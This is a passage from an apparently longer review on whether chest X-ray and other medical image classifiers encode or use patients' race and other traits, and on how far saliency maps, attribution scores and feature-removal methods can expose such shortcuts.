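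In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues reply that the second half of this conclusion doesn't follow. A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a diagnosis. The classifier encodes race if someone can work out the patient's race from the features, but it uses race only if the diagnosis depends on that information.

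A small example shows how far apart these can be. Let $d$ measure the signs of disease in an image and $r$ a pattern that goes with race, and suppose the classifier has two features:

$$f_1 = d + r, \qquad f_2 = d - r.$$

If a model's second-to-last layer computes two features, $d + r$ and $d - r$, where $d$ represents disease and $r$ represents race, a last layer that adds them gets $2d$, and the diagnosis doesn't depend on race at all. A new last layer that subtracts the second from the first gets $2r$, so it can predict race perfectly from the same two features.

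Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on several networks, using the Stanford X-rays. A network trained to detect disease gave AUCs of 0.78–0.80 for race. One trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs gave 0.77–0.79. Its training included no X-rays, so it can't have learned to diagnose by race. Even a network with random internal numbers scored 0.67–0.75. A classifier that uses race should pass this test, but passing doesn't show that it uses race, because networks that certainly don't also pass.

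To test whether their disease classifiers used race, the researchers trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, then checked whether the features that best separated the races also separated ill patients from healthy ones. Mostly these features did not, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the classifiers used race. They warn that they could have missed a weak link, and some of their statistical tests did suggest one.

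Resampling the test patients to even out differences in age and disease rates removed some of the gaps in error rates between Black and White patients. At Stanford, the classifier had wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients who had a finding on their X-ray, against 20% of White patients. After resampling, the figure was 20% for both. But a gap remained for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, with the classifier catching 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. A classifier can therefore do worse for one group even when there is no clear evidence that it uses group membership.

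Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the difference between encoding a patient trait and using it. They trained simple classifiers on the features of six general-purpose image models to detect ten findings in the Boston X-rays. Then they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from a given trait, retrained the classifiers, and checked how much worse the classifiers performed.

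| Trait | How well the features predict it (AUC) | Loss in diagnostic AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Removing information about heart failure from the features reduced the classifiers' performance about twelve times as much as removing information about race, even though the features encoded heart failure less well. The classifiers' AUCs differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, far more than their use of the encoded race information could plausibly explain. Kim and colleagues found that these gaps instead varied with how common each finding was in each group.

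After the subtraction, a more flexible network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91. A diagnostic classifier with a more flexible last layer might therefore use information about race that these simple ones couldn't.

### Turning the signal up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, test whether a classifier uses a trait by changing how strongly it encodes that trait. They add a second output that predicts the trait, and adjust the training so that the features shared by both outputs carry more or less information about it. They do this at 25 strengths, five times each. If the gaps in error rates between groups grow and shrink with the encoding, the classifier is probably using the trait as a shortcut.

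They first checked the method on age and pleural effusion. In one version of the training data, they dropped patients until those with an effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without. In another, they evened out the ages. They found a strong correlation (0.67) between how well a classifier encoded age and how unfair it was in the first version, and no clear link in the second. Among classifiers from both versions that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by 47% per decade of age in the first and by 1.6% in the second, so the amount of encoding was a poor guide to the harm.

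The test did find a shortcut involving race. Brown and colleagues trained classifiers on the Stanford X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, and those that encoded race more strongly were less fair between Black and White patients (a correlation of 0.47). Some of the fairer versions were just as accurate as the original. Glocker and colleagues had found no strong evidence that classifiers trained on the same collection used race, but they had studied other diagnoses, so both results can be right.

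A skin classifier gave the opposite result. Its acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than its other patients, it encoded age strongly, and it was much worse at recognising acne in older people. But changing how strongly it encoded age had no systematic effect on that gap. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients, or that there may have been too few examples of it. The evidence against a shortcut is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation was 0.18 and just missed statistical significance, while they treated a correlation of 0.22 in the original effusion data as evidence of a shortcut.

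This method requires a record of the trait for each patient, but nobody needs to know which pattern in the image reveals the trait. The method shows whether a shortcut exists, but not how much harm it does.

### Does a correction last at another hospital?

If a classifier does use race, developers can try to stop it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, some in the ordinary way and others with methods meant to remove shortcuts. One was group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had tried on Waterbirds. Another penalises a network if its features reveal the patient's group.

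Models that encoded a trait more strongly also had larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. For race and pleural effusion, the correlation was 0.71. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding that encoding was a poor guide across models from different datasets, because Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same dataset. On held-out Boston images, the corrective methods closed much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, but fairer models often did worse on other measures, such as how well their predicted probabilities matched how often disease was present.

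The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. The models that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be most accurate in other places, but fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was weak.

In one example, a classifier wrongly cleared ill men and ill women equally often at Stanford. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. A fairness score, like any score on held-out data, applies only to the population that supplied the test images.

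Across 42 comparisons, the models that were fairest at new hospitals were on average those that encoded the least information about patients' demographic groups, rather than those with the smallest fairness gaps where they were trained. Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so the evidence that this holds for race comes from those two hospitals.

Later work suggests that it isn't a dependable rule. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried blacking out everything but the lungs and their surroundings, and also simply cropping the X-ray to a box around the lungs. They trained on Boston images and tested at Stanford:

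| Method | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |

Blacking out reduced the encoding of race most, but it made the diagnoses worse and did not narrow the gap. Cropping reduced the encoding less but seems to have helped a little. On held-out Boston images, neither method changed the encoding much.

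### Where the signal comes from

In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) found in two widely used collections that the settings for taking and processing an X-ray influence what a network predicts about race, partly because of biases in the clinical data. Sutariya and Petersen name the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam as a major contributor. These findings cast doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' presumption that the hospitals in Boston and Stanford X-rayed patients of all races in the same way.

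Lotter then adjusted the classifiers for these differences without using anyone's race, which reduced the underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had reported. This is a point in favour of mechanistic insight. Tests against recorded race had revealed the problem, but finding part of its cause suggested a remedy that doesn't require knowing patients' race.

Another part of the signal may lie in the shades of grey. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether race can be predicted from a count of how many pixels have each shade, with no information about where the pixels are. Sutariya and Petersen report that it can. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal in the average brightness of different tissues, but an average discards most of what a full count contains. The result narrows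 down where the information is, but the shades could reflect the body, the machine or the processing.

Results vary for other kinds of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but predicted race less well and did not generalize to other institutions on that task. The researchers attribute the networks' limited success at predicting race to known differences between the groups, which the networks used as proxies. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity without images, from vital signs alone.

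*ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for detecting shortcuts, notes earlier findings that models can rely on information about where a microscope slide of tissue came from. If two hospitals serve different populations, a slide's origin could partly reveal the patient's race, though this possibility is not evidence that any particular model uses origin to infer race.

The source of the signal is partly known. Equipment, positioning and processing contribute to it, but Sutariya and Petersen still describe it as spread over the whole image.

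### Traits that nobody has recorded

The race studies support reliabilists on one point. Researchers showed that medical images contain information about a patient's race, and that at least one kind of classifier uses it, before anyone could describe the pattern. They needed a record of each patient's race, and they had reason to check it because they knew about unequal medical care. This fits the reply that a tester's background knowledge needn't be about the model.

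Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misdiagnose every Black patient, radiologists couldn't tell from the images. A hospital could still find out by counting the model's errors separately for each race. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits, and ask that image collections include self-reported race where possible.

Nobody can run that audit for a trait that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients share such a trait, and a classifier is right about 45 of them and 855 of the other 900, or 95%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which doesn't show that it does worse than a coin toss for patients with the trait. A search through the errors might group these patients if they also share something recorded, such as a postcode, but otherwise the hospital would see no pattern in the 100 errors.

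Yang and colleagues couldn't measure racial gaps in four of the six X-ray collections they used because those four don't record race. Gichoya and colleagues left out Hispanic patients because the hospitals recorded their ethnicity inconsistently, and Native American patients because there were too few.

The researchers knew the signal existed and had hundreds of thousands of labelled images, but they still couldn't isolate it. An explanationist might say that signals like this are why a doctor needs to know what a model responds to. But if justified belief required a description of every pattern a model uses, doctors might have to wait a long time before trusting even safe models.

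Many signals of this kind may be harmless or useful. Glocker and colleagues mention that networks can predict a patient's age, sex, smoking status and blood pressure from a photograph of the retina, and that another network used knee X-rays to predict how much pain people felt, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial differences in pain. Brown and colleagues point out that melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin, so a classifier that ignored skin colour might do worse. As with the nursing-home marker, a feature that isn't a sign of the disease itself may or may not lead to errors.

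Counting errors by group can fail too, because an error here means a disagreement with the recorded diagnosis. If doctors have tended to miss a disease in Black patients, the records will list some ill patients as healthy. A classifier that repeats those mistakes will then score better on Black patients than one that catches the disease. Glocker and colleagues note that resampling can't correct this. Someone has to relabel the images, and a reliabilist has as much reason as anyone to want this, since a diagnosis can match the record and still be false.

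## Can explanation methods find the shortcut instead?

A hospital can't count a classifier's errors separately for a trait that nobody has recorded. But if a program could show what the classifier responds to, someone might notice a shortcut they hadn't suspected. That is how Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered that a horse classifier relied on a tag in the corner of the photographs. Explanationists need such methods to work fairly dependably, because they ask doctors to know what a model responds to.

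### From one saliency map to thousands

The simplest saliency maps measure how much a model's output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain how it does this. A neural network consists of layers of units, and each unit adds up signals from the layer before. The method starts with the network's score for, say, "pneumonia", and divides it among the units that produced it. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to its total, then $i$ receives

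$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}} \, R_j.$$

For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Repeating this layer by layer gives every pixel a number, and the numbers add up to the original score.

Each map covers only one image. Most of the horse photographs had no tag, so a person who looked at a few maps could easily have missed it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a map for every image and sorts the maps into groups. It first measures how similar each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is, for instance by

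$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. (The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls off.) It then links each map to its nearest neighbours and looks for clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Ideally, each cluster corresponds to one way in which the model reaches its answer.

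Delzer and Bender give an example with handwritten digits, in which half of the zeros were red and every other digit was white. The maps for the zeros formed two clear clusters. In one, the network was responding to the colour, and in the other to the shape. A person still has to work out what each cluster means, and Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method only semi-automated.

### When nobody knows what to look for

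It is hard to check whether an explanation is right, since people rarely know what a network uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by adding known shortcuts to the training images. They trained networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to other images changed the output to the marked class more than 85% of the time.

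When the researchers knew about the tag and made saliency maps of images that had it, the maps mostly highlighted the tag. The researchers compared these maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0. For the hand X-rays, four kinds of saliency map scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps of networks that ignored the tag also tended to highlight it, and scored between 0.46 and 0.61. So a developer can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the network uses it. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

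They then considered a developer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without one. On such images, they compared the maps of a network that relied on the tag with those of a normal network and concluded that the maps gave no warning, but their results are less decisive. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the two networks' maps did differ. However, a developer usually has no normal network to compare with, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was responsible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic that some methods can detect unknown shortcuts, but it too compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut.

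Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"):

| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 |
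| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how strongly the output responds to a feature that someone named in advance. Only the people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the shortcut classifier. The saliency maps had some effect on people with no warning, who gave a normal classifier a median rating of 4 and the shortcut classifier a 3. But a 3 is neutral, and it would not have kept the classifier out of use.

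The students in the wolf and husky experiment did much better with saliency maps, but snow is much easier to recognise as a problem than a blurred background.

### What is proved about attribution scores

Methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients score each feature of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. They compare the output for that input with the output for a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average of the training data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that these scores can be no better than guessing for finding out how a model responds to a feature.

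Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_j$ for an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

An explanation method is linear if, for any model whose output is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution.

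A pixel can get the same score in two models that respond differently to small changes in its brightness. Suppose the input is a single pixel with a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is black, or 0. Both models output 0.1 for a black pixel and 0.9 for this one, so the pixel's score is 0.8 in both. The first model's output rises as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.2 and then stays flat. The second model's output stays flat up to 0.4 and then rises steeply. Dimming the pixel slightly therefore changes the second model's output but not the first's.

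Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the models can be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. Take any two ways in which an output could respond to changes in a feature near its present value. For any score, there is a model of each kind that receives it. So for any rule that uses only the score to decide whether a model responds to the feature,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{true-positive rate},$$

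where each rate is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for both. In particular, a score of zero doesn't show that a model ignores a feature. Researchers designing clinical trials have made that inference, concluding from scores near zero that certain rules about who could take part had no effect on survival.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores are informative for the networks people actually train. It also covers only changes that stop short of the baseline. In the example with one pixel, 0.8 is exactly how much the output would fall if the pixel went black, which may be what someone who wants to cover up a marker needs to know. (With many interacting pixels, the scores don't generally answer that question either.)

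The researchers therefore also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients identified the features that a network responded to about as well as guessing would. Simpler methods did better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. But the image test used single pixels, and a person looking for a marker would look for a whole highlighted patch, which may be easier.

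Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct test: change the feature many times and see what the model does. This requires somebody to choose the feature first.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result. When two features carry much the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones. No method can then rank all the features in a way that is both true to each model and the same for all of them. This matters most to someone who wants a general list of important features. It matters less to a doctor who uses one classifier, because a good explanation of a retrained copy should be different if the copy relies on something else.

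### Using explanations to repair a classifier

Delzer and Bender tested whether explanations help to correct shortcut classifiers. They used five sets of images:

- **Squares:** the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the brightness of the background was the shortcut.
- **Smiles:** the shortcut was how bold a watermark was.
- **Blond hair:** the shortcut was the person's gender.
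- **Breast tissue:** the network had to detect cancer, and the shortcut was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals.
- **Ovarian follicles:** the network had to identify the stage of growth, and the shortcut was size.

They made the first four deliberately difficult. In the harder versions, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the 800 training images, which left only eight images in each of the two groups where it didn't. A network trained on the squares scored 97.5% on held-out images that had the same shortcut, but 51.1% on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups.

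The researchers compared five ways to correct the networks. Two of them, group DRO and retraining only the network's last layer on a balanced sample, don't use explanations. Two more, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that is associated with the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

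The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image just enough to change the classifier's output. A teacher then decides whether the correct label has changed too, as it would if the edit turned a straight face into a smile. If the edit only made a watermark bolder, the correct label is still the old one, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with that label.

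The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the four groups, in per cent, and takes the better of the two methods in the third and fourth columns:

| Images | Uncorrected | Without explanations | P-ClArC or RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles | 51.3 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Breast tissue | 55.3 | 72.6 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
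| Breast tissue, easier version | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Methods that use explanations generally won, and CFKD had the best score in six of the nine comparisons the researchers made. But the comparison favoured it in one respect. Its teacher should be a human expert, and the researchers used a network trained on balanced data instead, so CFKD benefited from data without the shortcut. The methods without explanations also worked under a handicap. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, and here it had to repair one that had already learned the shortcut. (Bender is also one of the inventors of CFKD.)

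The other four methods need group labels, and the scores above depend on those labels being correct. When the researchers used SpRAy to produce the labels, it worked very well for the squares but much less well for the rest. It put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only 20% of them belonged there. For blond hair, it produced no usable labels. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's score on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is lower than the score of the uncorrected network.

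Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers picked out the clusters by eye, often after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters. The rare groups, with only eight or ten varied photographs, may have been too small to form clear clusters.

SpRAy did find two features that the researchers hadn't planned. Some of the tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in the training data every image with the bar showed healthy tissue. The photographs of faces formed clusters by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat both features as distractions, because they wanted labels for the shortcuts they had chosen. Both would be good leads for someone looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects, but nobody tested whether the networks relied on either one.

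### Removing features inside a network

A saliency map shows where in an image a model responds, but a single patch can contain several features. Some researchers look inside the network instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), people find these features much easier to interpret than the raw activity.

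In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trace which of these features cause a language model's output and how they feed into one another. In their repair method, SHIFT, a person reads through the features a classifier uses and switches off the irrelevant ones. For example, a classifier that guesses someone's profession from a text may rely on the person's gender. Someone who sees that one of its features responds to "she" and "her" can switch that feature off. Marks and colleagues report that this makes a classifier work better on new kinds of data.

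This improves on asking testers to guess, because the person doesn't need to have thought of gender beforehand. Switching a feature off is also an experiment, so it gives better evidence than a highlighted patch. But people can switch off only the features they recognise, and others may carry the same information, as Kim and colleagues found with race in chest X-rays.

### Two perfect predictors

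Oh and Jin argue that even if explanation methods could perfectly describe a perfectly accurate model, the description wouldn't show how the world works. We check a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with what happens, and we check an explanation by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares the model's inner workings with those of the thing it predicts.

They imagine two models that are right about every possible input and use no shortcut. One reaches its answers by steps that match the real process, and the other by different steps. As an illustration, take a triangular pile of logs, with one log in the top row, two in the next, and so on down to $n$. Someone built it row by row. One program adds up the rows, while another calculates

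$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Both programs always give the right answer. A correct explanation of the second program includes a step that divides by two, but that step doesn't correspond to anything people did when they built the pile.

Both models pass both checks perfectly. A scientist who has the first model and trusts its explanation will form a true belief about the process, but a scientist with the second would form a false belief with equally good support. Oh and Jin conclude that the first scientist was lucky and doesn't know how the process works. Tracing a network's internal circuits in more detail wouldn't help, since it only describes the network more fully.

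One reply is to build the model so that it can work only the way the real process does. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model could describe the world correctly. But the designers would already have to know the structure of the process, so they wouldn't learn it from the model.

This argument about scientific explanation is convincing, but it is no reason to distrust a diagnosis. As Oh and Jin accept, a doctor who wants to know whether a patient has pneumonia can use either kind of perfect predictor. Their argument is a problem, though, for anyone who hopes an explanation will expose a shortcut by itself. DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted markers the same way they highlighted lungs, and only someone who knew about X-rays could tell which was the mistake.

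### When explanations agree

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, address the prior question of how to tell whether an explanation describes the model correctly. There is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with, so they propose two tests of consistency. First, a single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Second, several methods that pass this test should agree with each other about the same model or output, but they shouldn't agree regardless of what they are explaining.

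Popular explanation methods often fail. Schuster and Boge cite work in which saliency maps of trained networks looked very similar to maps of networks with random internal numbers. In another study, adding a constant to every input changed the maps even though the network's outputs stayed the same. In some comparisons, SHAP has rarely agreed with LIME, another common method.

Schuster and Boge consider these tests necessary for trusting an explanation, but acknowledge that an explanation can pass them and still be wrong. The first test may also reject correct explanations of shortcut classifiers. If a classifier responds only to a marker, the correct explanation is the same for every X-ray from hospital A, however different the patients are. A method that reported this would seem to fail the test for giving very different cases the same explanation. Schuster and Boge allow for known exceptions,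 but someone still looking for the shortcut wouldn't know that this was one.

Their proposal is compatible with Oh and Jin's argument because the two concern different steps. Consistency between methods is evidence that an explanation fits the model, but it cannot show whether the model is using the right feature.

### Suspecting a feature and recognising one

It is often easier to recognise a feature as wrong when an explanation shows it than to suspect it in advance, as a targeted test requires. Nobody thought to ask whether a horse classifier was relying on a source tag, but anyone who sees the tag highlighted can tell that it isn't part of a horse.

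Finding the shortcut is much harder when the feature has no clear location or shape. A saliency map for a network that predicts race from X-rays would probably highlight most of the image, since nearly every part carries some of the signal. An expert may also recognise a feature without being able to say whether the model is wrong to use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that general knowledge of the world helps with this, but the answer still depends on the task.

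CFKD requires less of the teacher than the other methods do, because the teacher only has to say whether an edited image still has the same label, not what changed. But even this takes expertise. CFKD brought no improvement on the easier version of the tissue images, and Delzer and Bender couldn't work out why, because they weren't able to judge whether the edited tissue looked cancerous.

Recognising a tag in a saliency map doesn't show that the network uses it, since these maps also highlight tags that a network ignores. To check, someone has to remove the tag and run the model again. A developer can do that, and can look through thousands of maps first. A doctor who sees one map beside one diagnosis can do neither, and is in much the same position as the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study who had no warning.
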